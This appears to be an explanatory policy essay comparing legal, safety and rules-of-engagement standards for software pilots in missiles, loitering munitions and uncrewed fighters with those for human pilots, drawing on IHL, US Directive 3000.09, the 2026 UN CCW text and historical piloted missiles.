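# Safety and rules-of-engagement standards for AI pilots in missiles and drones, compared with those for human-piloted aircraft

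## Machine pilots and the standards human pilots already meet

A machine pilot is software that flies an armed aircraft or a munition. In some systems it also finds, selects or attacks targets. Air forces already require human combat pilots to fly safely, obey the law of armed conflict and their orders, and answer for what they do. They set different and far fewer requirements for guided missiles. Machine pilots resemble human pilots in some respects and missiles in others, which raises the question of whether they should meet the same standards as human pilots, or stricter, looser or different ones.

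Suppose two fighter jets are on patrol, one flown by a human pilot and the other by software. Both have the same radar, a radar-guided missile ready to fire, and an unidentified aircraft forty kilometres ahead. The human pilot checks whether the aircraft answers her jet's electronic identification signal, asks a controller about airliners in the area, and reviews the day's orders before deciding whether to fire. If she fires on an airliner, investigators will ask what she knew at the time, and she may face a court-martial. The software can compare the radar return with stored signatures faster than she can read her display. But no court can try the software, and it will use the controller's information and the day's orders only if engineers built it to do so.

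In Swedish test flights in 2025, the manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an AI agent from the defence company Helsing, take control of a Gripen E fighter with a human pilot aboard (Saab, 2025). Centaur flew combat manoeuvres beyond visual range, where a pilot can detect the opponent only through sensors, and cued the human pilot to fire. By the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur was flying against a crewed Gripen D, with simulated weapons, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. During these engagements, the human pilot could take back control and remained responsible.

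### From the missile to the uncrewed fighter

The table orders four kinds of system by how closely they resemble a crewed fighter.

| System | Who or what steers | Who or what chooses the target | Does it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missile | Onboard guidance, often with corrections from the launching aircraft | Usually the person who launches it | No |
| Loitering munition (a single-use armed drone that circles before diving on a target) | An operator by radio, or onboard software | An operator in many models, software in some | Not after an attack |
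| Remotely piloted drone | A crew on the ground | The crew | Yes |
| Uncrewed fighter | Software, on a human's broad instructions | A human, in current US plans | Yes |

Once a person has picked the target, the AIM-120, a common American air-to-air missile, steers itself toward it with nobody controlling it by hand. The launching aircraft's sensors supply the target's position. The missile heads for a predicted meeting point, takes corrections over a data link, and switches on its own small radar for the last stretch. After the US Air Force fired one from an uncrewed jet at a simulated target in July 2026, its chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the missile had not just left the aircraft but "was tracking the target".

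Whether a person or the weapon chooses the target is less settled for loitering munitions. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators largely piloted early versions of the American Switchblade 600 until the final dive, when its guidance could pursue the selected target even if the radio link failed. By contrast, the Israeli Harpy could, from the early 1990s, detect and attack enemy radars without an operator selecting the particular radar. The operator's role does not depend on engineering alone. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

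A remotely piloted drone, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, has a human pilot, who sits on the ground. Air forces still train and qualify these crews, and orders on the use of force bind them as they would bind a pilot in the air.

Uncrewed fighters are the newest of the four. The US Air Force's versions, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), fly alongside crewed fighters, and the first production contracts were awarded in June 2026 (Stassis, 2026, Military Times). One of the two models, Anduril's YFQ-44A, made the July missile shot. General Atomics' YFQ-42A followed by the end of November, firing from an internal weapons bay (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). Other countries had already gone beyond simulated targets in late 2025, when Turkey's Kizilelma and the Australian-developed MQ-28A each shot down a target in the air (FlightGlobal, 2025, *From Avalon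 to Dubai, CCAs steal the spotlight*).

### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

The software on an uncrewed fighter has two parts. Flight autonomy handles takeoff and landing, holds a flight path, and keeps the aircraft within safe limits of speed and load. Mission autonomy handles tactics, sensors and weapons, and turns a brief instruction from a human into a series of actions. A pilot in a nearby fighter might tell the drone to search an area, and the mission software would work out the route, the spacing and the use of the radar, while the flight software flew the aircraft.

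Different companies can write the flight software and the mission autonomy. Collins Aerospace and Shield AI supply mission autonomy for the American jets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). In February 2026 the Collins program directed a YFQ-42A for more than four hours, interpreting commands from an operator on the ground. Separate flight software had already managed push-button take-offs and landings. The aircraft manufacturers are responsible for joining the two through a government-owned standard, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The standard lets the Air Force change supplier without changing the aircraft.

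For anyone writing standards, a new mission program in an old airframe is something like a new pilot in a familiar jet. The existing evidence that the aircraft can land safely may still hold, but the evidence about how it treats an unidentified contact may have to be gathered again from the start.

### Three kinds of standard on a crewed fighter

Safety standards cover the aircraft, its weapons and the person flying it. Airworthiness standards require engineers to show that the design is fit to fly within stated limits. Weapon safety standards require, among other things, that a missile leave the aircraft without hitting it and not arm too early. Pilots must pass medical examinations, training and repeated check flights, and those who fail can lose the right to fly.

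Air forces have begun to apply the first two to uncrewed fighters with little change. The YFQ-42A's early flights supplied data on both airworthiness and flight autonomy, according to Aerotech News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025). Before the July shot, the YFQ-44A flew with inert weapons so that testers could see how it handled, and they then checked that it carried out operator commands exactly, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026). Qualification is harder to carry over because examiners have far less experience of how software behaves outside its tests than of how trained people behave. Their long experience with people lets them infer a great deal about a pilot's unobserved sorties from watching a few.

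Conduct standards govern whom and what a pilot may attack. They come from international humanitarian law (IHL) and rules of engagement (ROE), and a pilot has to satisfy both.

Under accountability standards, commanders answer for the orders they give and, within limits, for what their subordinates do. Every member of the US forces must also comply with the law of war in good faith, refuse clearly illegal orders and report possible violations, according to *Brief Overview of the Law of War* by Paul Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's chief lawyer. Breaches can lead to a court-martial, prosecution in federal court or, in some circumstances, an international tribunal, according to the reference site PolicyRisk (2026). Software can perform some of these duties. Engineers can program a machine pilot never to fire inside a given area, whoever gives the order, and to record everything it does. But a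 person still has to read the recording and recognise that something went wrong before a violation can be reported.

### What the law requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), which military lawyers also call the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs fighting once an armed conflict exists. Three of its principles apply directly to a pilot who is ready to fire a missile.

**Distinction** requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in promoting this law, gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to take soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful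 target only while the army uses it that way. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) contrasts such cases with objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and fighter jets, whose status changes much less from hour to hour.

The two pilots on patrol, then, will rarely be unsure of an enemy fighter's legal status, but they may struggle to tell whether the aircraft ahead is one. The Pentagon addressed this kind of doubt when it revised its Law of War Manual in 2023. *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), a commentary on a Duke University site, called the change a mistake that could endanger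 civilians and warfighters. The duty as stated puts no number on how much information is enough. A human pilot can work without a number, but software that fires on its own identification needs a threshold, which someone has to write or train into it. The ICRC argues that judgements about a person's status cannot be turned into numbers at all, though this objection is weaker for a type of military aircraft with a known shape and radar signature.

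**Proportionality** applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Suppose an enemy reconnaissance drone is passing over a full stadium. It is a military objective, but shooting it down could kill many people to prevent a few minutes of filming. The pilot has to judge this before attacking, based on what she can reasonably foresee, and an unexpectedly good or bad result does not by itself change whether her decision was lawful.

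The rule of **precautions** requires an attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose a means of attack that limits harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. A pilot who hears the unknown aircraft answer on a civilian emergency frequency, with a plausible airline callsign, must check further or break off.

### How rules of engagement differ from law

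Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a military authority that set out when, where and against whom its forces may use force. The authority can change them overnight. ROE may restrict force more than the law does, but they may never permit what the law prohibits. For example, the law may allow a pilot to shoot an enemy fighter that she has identified by radar alone, while the ROE require her to confirm it by a second method, or forbid her to fire across a border because the government does not want a wider war. If she disobeys, she may be disciplined even if the shot did not violate the law of war.

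US forces work from a standing set of rules of engagement (ROE) that took effect in June 2005. According to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for military lawyers, these rules cover self-defence and the use of force to accomplish a mission, and serve as a common template for operations from peacekeeping to war. Commanders may also use ROE to reinforce the law, for example by repeating the ban on destroying religious property. Lawyers review the rules for consistency with the law, so a pilot who follows them can usually expect to be acting legally, but she still has a duty to refuse a clearly illegal order.

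A machine pilot could therefore comply with IHL and still be unfit for a particular operation if nobody has found a way to give it that operation's orders or change them in flight.

### What a missile has to meet

The missile itself does not have to meet these standards. Engineers test it as a munition, checking whether it separates cleanly, guides to the target and detonates only when it should, and they report the results as rates. An air force can buy a type of missile knowing that a certain share will miss, but it does not set a permitted rate of mistaken shots for its pilots.

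Weapons also go through paper reviews. A US memorandum of September 2026 on counter-drone weapons mentions a safety review and a legal review, and calls for the legal review within ten days of the reviewers receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. These reviews cover the weapon and its intended uses. The person who launches a particular attack remains responsible for conduct in it and for following the ROE. The law has long distinguished between the weapon and its use in a given attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (Schmitt, 2013) cites the jurist Yoram Dinstein for the point that using a weapon indiscriminately in one engagement does not make the weapon itself unlawful.

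Critics of autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, think this separation fails for such weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) reports their argument that these weapons lack the human-level judgement distinction requires, a technical fault that better decisions by commanders would not fix. The ICRC partly agrees. It regards a weapon as indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand or predict its effects well enough to direct it at a military objective. For other autonomous weapons, it holds that the legal duty stays with people, and that whoever activates the weapon must be satisfied in advance that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, will be lawful.

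How much a person must foresee when launching a weapon depends largely on how long it will fly. An air-to-air missile may fly for a minute or two towards an aircraft that its launcher has already identified, and little is likely to change on the way. A loitering munition may search for hours, during which an airliner can enter the area or soldiers can return a borrowed truck to its owner.

An uncrewed fighter can fly for a long time and then has to return and land, perhaps over a town, which is a strong reason to hold it to an aircraft's safety standards, whatever standards apply to its conduct. There is more choice about the conduct standards. An air force could treat the machine pilot as part of a weapon, like a missile's guidance system, and hold the human who sends it out responsible for everything it does. It could also require evidence, before anyone arms the aircraft, that the software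 can identify targets and follow rules of engagement as well as the pilot it replaces. Neither approach would make the software answerable to a court, so a human would still have to bear the duties that depend on punishment.

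## Why missiles have no human pilot, and which reasons apply to a machine

Missiles almost never have a pilot, so air forces have never needed conduct standards for one. Japan and Germany built two exceptions near the end of the Second World War. Their record helps show which objections to putting a pilot in a missile concern the human body and which would also apply to software.

### The missiles that had pilots

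Japan's Yokosuka MXY-7 Ohka ("cherry blossom") was a 1,200-kilogram warhead with wooden wings, three solid-fuel rockets and a cockpit with a few basic instruments. Its range was only 37 kilometres, so a bomber had to carry it most of the way. After release, the pilot glided towards a ship, fired the rockets and dived at more than 900 kilometres an hour. A Smithsonian text on Google Arts & Culture compares kamikaze aircraft to guided missiles with a human being as the computer. The pilot had to find a moving target and keep correcting the aim until impact, as a missile's seeker does now.

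Japan built 852 Ohkas, including trainers and, by March 1945, 755 of the main combat model, according to the RAF Museum's *Yokosuka MXY7 Ohka*. On the first mission, that month, American fighters shot down every bomber carrying them (the museum counts 16, other histories 18). Of about 300 Ohkas available for the Okinawa campaign, the navy sent out 74 and lost 56, either along with their bombers or in attacks. The Ohkas sank or wrecked three ships, including the destroyer USS Mannert L. Abele, and badly damaged three more, but they hit no aircraft carrier or battleship. The slow bombers carrying them were the weak point, so better steering in the last few kilometres would probably have changed little.

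Germany's Fieseler Fi 103R was a piloted version of the unmanned V-1 flying bomb. The V-1's autopilot held its course well enough to hit a city, but not a ship. Engineers added a cockpit just in front of the engine intake and put a compressed-air cylinder in the autopilot's place. A bomber would release the Fi 103R near the target, and the pilot would aim it, throw off the canopy and jump just before impact. Because the intake was right behind the cockpit, his estimated chance of surviving the jump was below 1 per cent.

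About 175 were ready by October 1944, but Germany never used one in combat. The first two powered flights ended in crashes, and in November another aircraft lost a wing in flight. By then the Allied armies were established in France, so there was no invasion fleet left to attack. In July Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had objected to wasting men and machines on the Allies in France and suggested Soviet power stations as a better target. Werner Baumbach, who took command of the unit in October, preferred the Mistel, an explosive-filled bomber with a fighter mounted on top. The fighter's pilot aimed the bomber, released it and flew home. In March 1945 Baumbach and Speer persuaded Hitler that suicide missions were foreign to German military tradition, and Baumbach disbanded the unit.

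German bomber crews had also been steering bombs onto ships by radio since 1943. A person could therefore guide a weapon from outside it, which removed most of the military case for putting a pilot inside.

### Testing the objections on software

Even if people volunteered to die, a human pilot would make a missile worse. A fit pilot in a pressure suit can withstand about nine times the force of gravity for a few seconds, while many air-to-air missiles turn at thirty times or more. Pilots also tire, and a loitering munition may have to circle for hours after years in storage. A pilot needs a seat, breathable air, a canopy and displays, and can weigh 100 kilograms with flying gear, while an entire AIM-120 missile weighs about 160. Training a fighter pilot takes years and costs millions of dollars, and a pilot who dies on the first mission cannot pass on what they learned.

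Software has no body, and the electronics that run it can be very tough. The guidance units in some artillery shells survive more than 10,000 times the force of gravity when the gun fires. But software still needs a processor, electrical power and cooling, and a small munition has little room for them. A program that identifies vehicles well on a large computer may have to be cut down to fit. Anyone judging such a weapon should therefore ask for test results from the version and processor that will fly.

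Losing a trained pilot hardly matters when the pilot is a program, because the air force can load another copy into the next missile. But if the program mistakes a fuel lorry for a missile launcher, identical copies will tend to repeat the mistake in the same conditions, while another human pilot might not. An enemy who discovers the mistake can exploit it against the whole stock of missiles. An update can correct every copy, but it can also introduce a new fault into all of them. It therefore makes sense to qualify software by version, whereas an air force qualifies human pilots individually.

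The remaining reason, certain death, counts against using a machine pilot only if the machine has interests that matter morally. Many philosophers hold that this requires sentience, meaning experiences that feel good or bad. Others think that lasting goals of its own might be enough. The AI company Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, while Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, holds that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer (*Can AI 'feel' pain?*, Business Standard, October 2026). Suleyman has since argued that teaching models that their welfare matters would make them very hard to control (TechSpot, December 2026). This dispute is about large general-purpose models. The guidance software in today's missiles is far simpler, and there is little reason to think it has experiences. Even for a more capable program, it is unclear whether destroying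 one of a thousand identical copies would be anything like a death. The objection is weak for current munitions, but it would deserve another look if someone proposed putting a large general-purpose model into a single-use weapon.

### What a person aboard can still do

The advantages of a human pilot are harder to list, because many of them show up only when something unexpected happens. Suppose a pilot has orders to destroy a bridge while an armoured column is crossing it. When she arrives, the column has gone and farm tractors are crossing instead, pulling trailers with mattresses tied to them. She can tell that these are probably civilians fleeing, even though her orders didn't mention them. She may doubt the order, call the controller, and return without bombing if she gets no good answer.

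Engineers can give software part of this ability. They can train it to detect tractors and program it to hold fire when the scene differs too much from the briefing. But they have to decide in advance which differences matter, because a program that held fire over every difference would be useless in a war. Aircrew also make bad decisions, through fear, fatigue or a wrong first impression. An uncrewed aircraft puts no crew at risk, so its commanders can let it wait or fly closer before it fires. The lack of a crew is also relevant to when a machine should be allowed to fire in self-defence.

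Whether an attack can be called off depends on the type of weapon as much as on who flies it. On 25 May 1945, bad weather turned back most of the bombers carrying Ohkas, Japan's piloted missiles, to Okinawa. Once a bomber had released its Ohka, the Ohka's pilot could miss on purpose but could not return. Crewed and uncrewed fighters can both land with their weapons still aboard. A missile has to come down somewhere once launched, so for many types the last real chance to call off the attack is before launch.

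### Redirecting or aborting a missile in flight

A data link can move that last chance closer to impact. The missile reports its position, and some types also send back a picture from a camera in the nose. An operator who sees or hears of a problem can send a new aim point or an order to abort. For an abort, the operator or the mission planners must have picked a harmless place for the missile to crash, unless it can destroy itself safely in the air.

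The US Navy's Block IV Tomahawk, a cruise missile in service since 2004, has a two-way satellite link that lets controllers redirect it in flight to any of 15 targets loaded before launch, or to new coordinates. It can circle while they decide. Some versions of the Israeli Spike, a much smaller anti-tank missile, trail a fibre-optic cable that lets the gunner see the view from the missile's nose and steer it to another vehicle or into open ground.

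A Tomahawk can fly for more than an hour, long enough for a controller to receive a new report and consult a lawyer before deciding whether to abort, but a Spike gunner has well under a minute. Both missiles need someone watching, and one controller with twenty missiles in the air cannot give each the attention a pilot would. Enemies can also jam radio links, though not fibre-optic cables. A standard that relies on in-flight abort should therefore specify how late an abort can still work and what the missile does if the link fails before then.

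### Is a missile that can recognise a school bus safer?

Onboard software could cover the last seconds, when a human is too slow or out of contact. Supporters of smarter munitions argue that a missile able to recognise a school bus and turn away must be safer than one that hits whatever is at the aim point. Storm Shadow, an Anglo-French cruise missile, already has a limited form of this ability. Near the end of its flight, it compares an infrared image with a stored picture of the target. If the two do not match and the danger to civilians is high, it can fly to a crash point that planners chose beforehand.

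The argument is strong when the software can only cancel an attack. Suppose a human has picked a bridge as the target, and the program can either let the missile continue or divert it into an empty field. If the program fails to detect a bus on the bridge, the missile hits it, as an ordinary missile would. If the program detects a bus that is not there, the missile is wasted, which can be serious when troops are depending on the strike. An enemy who learns what the program looks for might also paint lorries yellow so that it mistakes them for buses. But provided the field really is empty, the program cannot make the missile hit anyone it would otherwise have missed.

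The critics are right that software adds unpredictability when it can also choose another target. If it turns away from the bridge and attacks a vehicle two kilometres further on, it may spare the bus but kill a family that an ordinary missile would not have harmed. With cancel-only software, whoever launches the missile has two places to check, the aim point and the crash point. If the software can also choose targets, they have to foresee how it will classify everything within reach, which makes the ICRC's condition of predictable effects much harder to meet.

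So a standard could set lower requirements for software that can only cancel a strike than for software that can retarget. Regulators would still need to measure how often the program fails to recognize real buses, and to know how commanders will behave once they have it. If civilians enter the aim point in 2 of every 100 shots, and the software turns the missile away in nine of ten such cases, the expected number of strikes on civilians per 100 shots falls from 2 to 0.2. If commanders trust the feature so much that they fire 1,000 shots under the same conditions, the expected number returns to 2, and civilians are no safer even though the software worked as designed.

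### Does an empty cockpit make force easier to order?

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), warned that armed drones may also lower the political threshold for using force because they seem less risky to the state that sends them. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, 2017) describes a survey experiment that tested attitudes of this kind, run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Half the respondents read about a drone and half about a crewed aircraft in otherwise similar scenarios.

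AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* reports that almost 70 per cent of respondents were willing to send a drone into contested territory, compared with 38 per cent for a crewed aircraft. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* reports that 72 per cent of the US public would shoot down an adversary's drone in disputed territory, while 45 per cent would shoot down a crewed aircraft. People were less willing to retaliate for the loss of a drone. Only 23 per cent would shoot down an adversary's aircraft after losing a drone, compared with 64 per cent after losing a crewed aircraft.

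On 20 June 2019, an Iranian missile destroyed a US RQ-4 surveillance drone over the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone was in its airspace, which the United States denied. An Iranian commander said his forces could also have shot down a nearby US patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard, but chose not to. President Trump's advisers prepared strikes on three Iranian sites. According to *'How Many People Will Be Killed?'* (Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann, 2019), Trump asked how many people would die, was told 150, and called off the strikes. He told NBC that he "didn't think it was proportionate" to the loss of an unmanned drone. He was weighing the response against the loss, which is a different comparison from the one in the IHL rule of proportionality. The United States responded with cyberattacks and sanctions.

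This one decision is weak evidence. Trump had long opposed a war in the Middle East, and members of Congress had urged caution that day, as Lemire and colleagues also report. In leaked messages, Britain's ambassador doubted that the casualty estimate was the real reason. By Trump's own account, the strikes were ten minutes away, so the two countries came close to fighting even without a crew aboard the aircraft.

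In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg made a more controlled comparison. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team thirty minutes to recommend a response to a crisis between two invented countries. In four games, a missile brought down an unarmed US Predator drone. In the other three, it brought down a crewed reconnaissance aircraft and killed all four people aboard. None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. Seven games are too few for statistics, and officers in a classroom do not face voters or grieving families. But in a survey of 158 US officers, respondents also favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued.

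Lin-Greenberg also notes that Russia publicly ignored the loss of a drone to Turkey in October 2015, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys after Turkey shot down a crewed jet a month later. In his later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate, producing "more but milder conflicts" (quoted in Schleusener).

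Whether that is a good trade depends on how many more conflicts there are, and the research gives no total. Much of it also measures what happens after a state loses a drone, rather than the harm to people the drone attacks. Lin-Greenberg warns of a "moral hazard", in which leaders who see drones as cheap get into more confrontations, and says the effect of greater autonomy is an open question, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Another of his wargames suggested that leaders who expect no retaliation may be quicker to shoot drones down.

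The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is harder to interpret. Iran had shot down 30 US Reapers by early July, according to a US official in ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). In May, US forces struck Iranian air defences soon after Iran had downed at least one drone, according to an analyst in Common Dreams' *Iran Says It Shot Down US Reaper Drone* who drew on Iranian sources. But the analyst also said that Iran had fired missiles at US ships just before, and the US military described its strikes as self-defence. Once two states are fighting, the loss of a drone is only one of many reasons to strike, so the restraint that Lin-Greenberg found in crises may not carry over to war.

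The concern about absent pilots applies most directly to uncrewed fighters, which could take over missions that now put a crew at risk. It is a weak objection to better software in a missile, which had no pilot to remove. Remotely piloted drones already keep crews out of danger, but software could let a force fly many more aircraft than it has crews for. Passing a flying or target-identification test would not address the concern. A government could partly address it by requiring the same level of approval to send an armed uncrewed aircraft into contested airspace as to send a crewed one.

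## Classifying the system as a munition or an aircraft

A government has to decide which uncrewed machines count as aircraft before it can set rules for sending them out. The Switchblade 600 has wings, a motor and a camera, as many reconnaissance drones do, but armies buy and store it as ammunition. The classification determines which rules apply. An air force expects test statistics for both munitions and aircraft, but for an aircraft it also wants proof of airworthiness, maintenance records and a named person in command of each flight.

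Classifying a system as a munition or an aircraft does not determine who picks the target. US forces use a separate classification for that, and in September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on another. The same weapon can be classified differently under the two.

### Who selects the target under US policy

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, divides weapons according to what the operator does. The White House ordered an update in 2026, but the debate still runs on the 2023 definitions:

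- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets with no further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

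A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks. A general class of targets does not qualify, even one as narrow as a single model of tank. An operator who picks out four tanks beside a bridge has therefore selected a target group, while one who tells the weapon to attack any T-72 in the valley has left the selection to the weapon.

The operator can hand over almost all other tasks to a semi-autonomous weapon, which may search for possible targets, track them, alert the operator, rank the targets the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact. According to CNAS (2021), the US military added such functions to its munitions and fire-control systems as computers became smaller and better.

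How well a system flies does not affect whether it is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous. An uncrewed jet that could take off, join a formation and dodge missiles without help would still be semi-autonomous if it fired only at aircraft that a human had picked. A slow propeller drone that circles until a radar switches on, and then dives on it, is autonomous. The term "semi-autonomous" on a data sheet therefore does not indicate whether the machine can land safely.

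The definitions also overlap. An autonomous weapon "can" select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is "intended" to attack only what an operator has selected. A drone with target-selection software that its users never switch on fits both descriptions. The directive's approval rules, which require senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons, apply to a weapon if the military intends it to work autonomously in any mode. That intention can easily change, so if only a menu setting separates the autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, an assessor needs to know who controls the setting.

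The directive does not cover some weapons, including mines and munitions that an operator guides by hand. It probably does not cover a Spike missile when the gunner steers it all the way to the target.

### The UN characterisation

A group of governmental experts adopted the UN text, a set of elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the key paragraph, which defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological ...". The system must be able to identify, select and attack a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

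This differs from the December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), which required the combination to be "functionally integrated" and did not mention loss of life in its main sentence. As in that draft, a weapon counts as autonomous if a human has only set the parameters of its targets. The group then added an exception for cases in which people have determined a specific target or group of targets. This exception would normally cover ordinary fire-and-forget missiles.

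Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how the group understood the paragraph. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that the test is what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function. He also said that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a formation they have identified. The exception does not apply if they name only a class of targets and the system picks objects from it. The Pentagon's definition of a target group is very close to the UN text on this point.

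Lethality also depends on what the weapon can do, so a weapon that can kill still counts when its user sends it against an empty vehicle. South Korea wanted the main sentence to include lethal force, while Panama objected that the law also protects civilians from injury and protects their property. The final text is a compromise, with loss of life in the main sentence and a separate clause for less deadly uses.

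States were still arguing about the exception in the final week. In the debate of 31 August, reported in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh asked for the words "group of specific targets", so that a human would have determined each target in the group. Ireland was worried about time and distance, and argued that the longer a weapon operates, the less anyone can rely on the operator's original assessment of the target. It backed a Brazilian proposal to tie the exception to the moment and circumstances of the attack. The understandings that the chair recorded four days later contain no time limit.

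Aurel Sari, the international lawyer who wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, is more concerned about the phrase "operating together". In a military network, one aircraft may detect a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and a third machine may fire. These roles can change during a battle, so it may be impossible to list the parts of the "weapon system" in advance. A radar aircraft might need a legal review as part of a weapon because its data could be used in an attack. The chair, however, thought the new phrase meant the same as the old one. Uncrewed fighters will often depend on other aircraft's sensors, so anyone assessing one should have a list of the outside sources that can give it a target.

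For now, the text is not legally binding. Turkey stated before the adoption that it creates no new legal obligations. In November, the convention's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The text also contains no performance standard for test engineers. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability and reliability.

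### When an uncrewed aircraft is a military aircraft

An older test comes from the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which a commission of jurists drafted in 1923. The rules never became a treaty, but military lawyers still use them as a guide. Under them, only military aircraft may exercise belligerent rights, including the right to attack. A military aircraft must carry an external mark of its nationality and military character, a member of the armed forces must command it, and its whole crew must be military.

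The HPCR Manual, which a research program at Harvard University published in 2009 after years of work with legal experts, adapts this test to aircraft with nobody aboard. It is not a treaty either. For an aircraft to count as military under the manual,

- a state's armed forces must operate it;
- it must bear that state's military markings;
- a member of the armed forces must command it; and
- a crew under military discipline must control it, fly it or program it in advance.

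Because programming in advance is an option, an uncrewed aircraft can qualify even without a radio link. The manual also expressly allows uncrewed combat aircraft to carry out attacks.

An uncrewed fighter can meet all four conditions, though the one about the crew needs careful interpretation. The mission software may have been trained by a company's engineers, who are not under military discipline. It makes more sense to treat the service members who load the mission and give the jet its instructions as the crew. An air force can avoid most of the argument by naming a commander for every sortie.

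Missiles do not need this status, because the manual treats them as weapons that armed forces launch. Loitering munitions are physically aircraft, since wings or rotors hold them up, but they are easier to treat as weapons because they destroy themselves when they attack. A quadcopter that drops a grenade and flies back is harder to classify. It behaves like an aircraft, but the soldier flying it may have bought it in a shop and never marked it.

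The law treats the software aboard as equipment, whether the vehicle is a munition or an aircraft. Combatants are people. They may take part in fighting, an enemy may not prosecute them merely for doing so, and they become prisoners of war if captured. A captured drone and its software are enemy property. In 2019 the UN expert group affirmed guiding principles, reproduced by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, including that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because they cannot transfer accountability to machines. A US statement to the group, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), described autonomous weapons as "tools for human use", however sophisticated they become.

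A machine pilot therefore cannot be a crew member, though an air force can still give it something like a pilot's check flight.

### Putting real systems through the tests

The AIM-120 is the simplest case. Its launching crew normally selects one aircraft as the target. The directive counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the missile's own radar will find only the selected aircraft or group when it begins to search. If a pilot fired into a crowded patch of sky without choosing an aircraft, the missile would select the target.

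A Harpy's users choose an area and a type of radar signal, and the drone dives on a radar that matches. The newer Harpy NG can stay in the air for up to nine hours. Enemy air-defence radars are a class of targets, so the Harpy fits the Pentagon's definition of autonomous, although Just Security says only that it "arguably" does. These radars are military by nature, but the law requires attackers to direct a weapon at a specific military objective, and lawyers disagree about whether a class of targets can be one, according to SIPRI (2023).

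Early versions of the Switchblade 600 were semi-autonomous because an operator flew them until the final dive. Anduril's Altius is harder to classify. The company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", someone who supervises and can stop an attack, which would make it an operator-supervised weapon. In practice, an operator reportedly approves each target, which would make it semi-autonomous. The UN test depends on capability, so the drone's reported ability to carry out a whole mission alone could be enough to meet it, whatever its users' policy. Its users could reply that the exception applies because a person determines each target. The chair's explanation does not clearly settle which argument is right.

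Russia began using the V2U loitering munition in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. If so, it is autonomous under both definitions. However, the description comes from Russia's opponent in the war, and a drone that can recognise a tank may still be attacking one an operator chose before launch.

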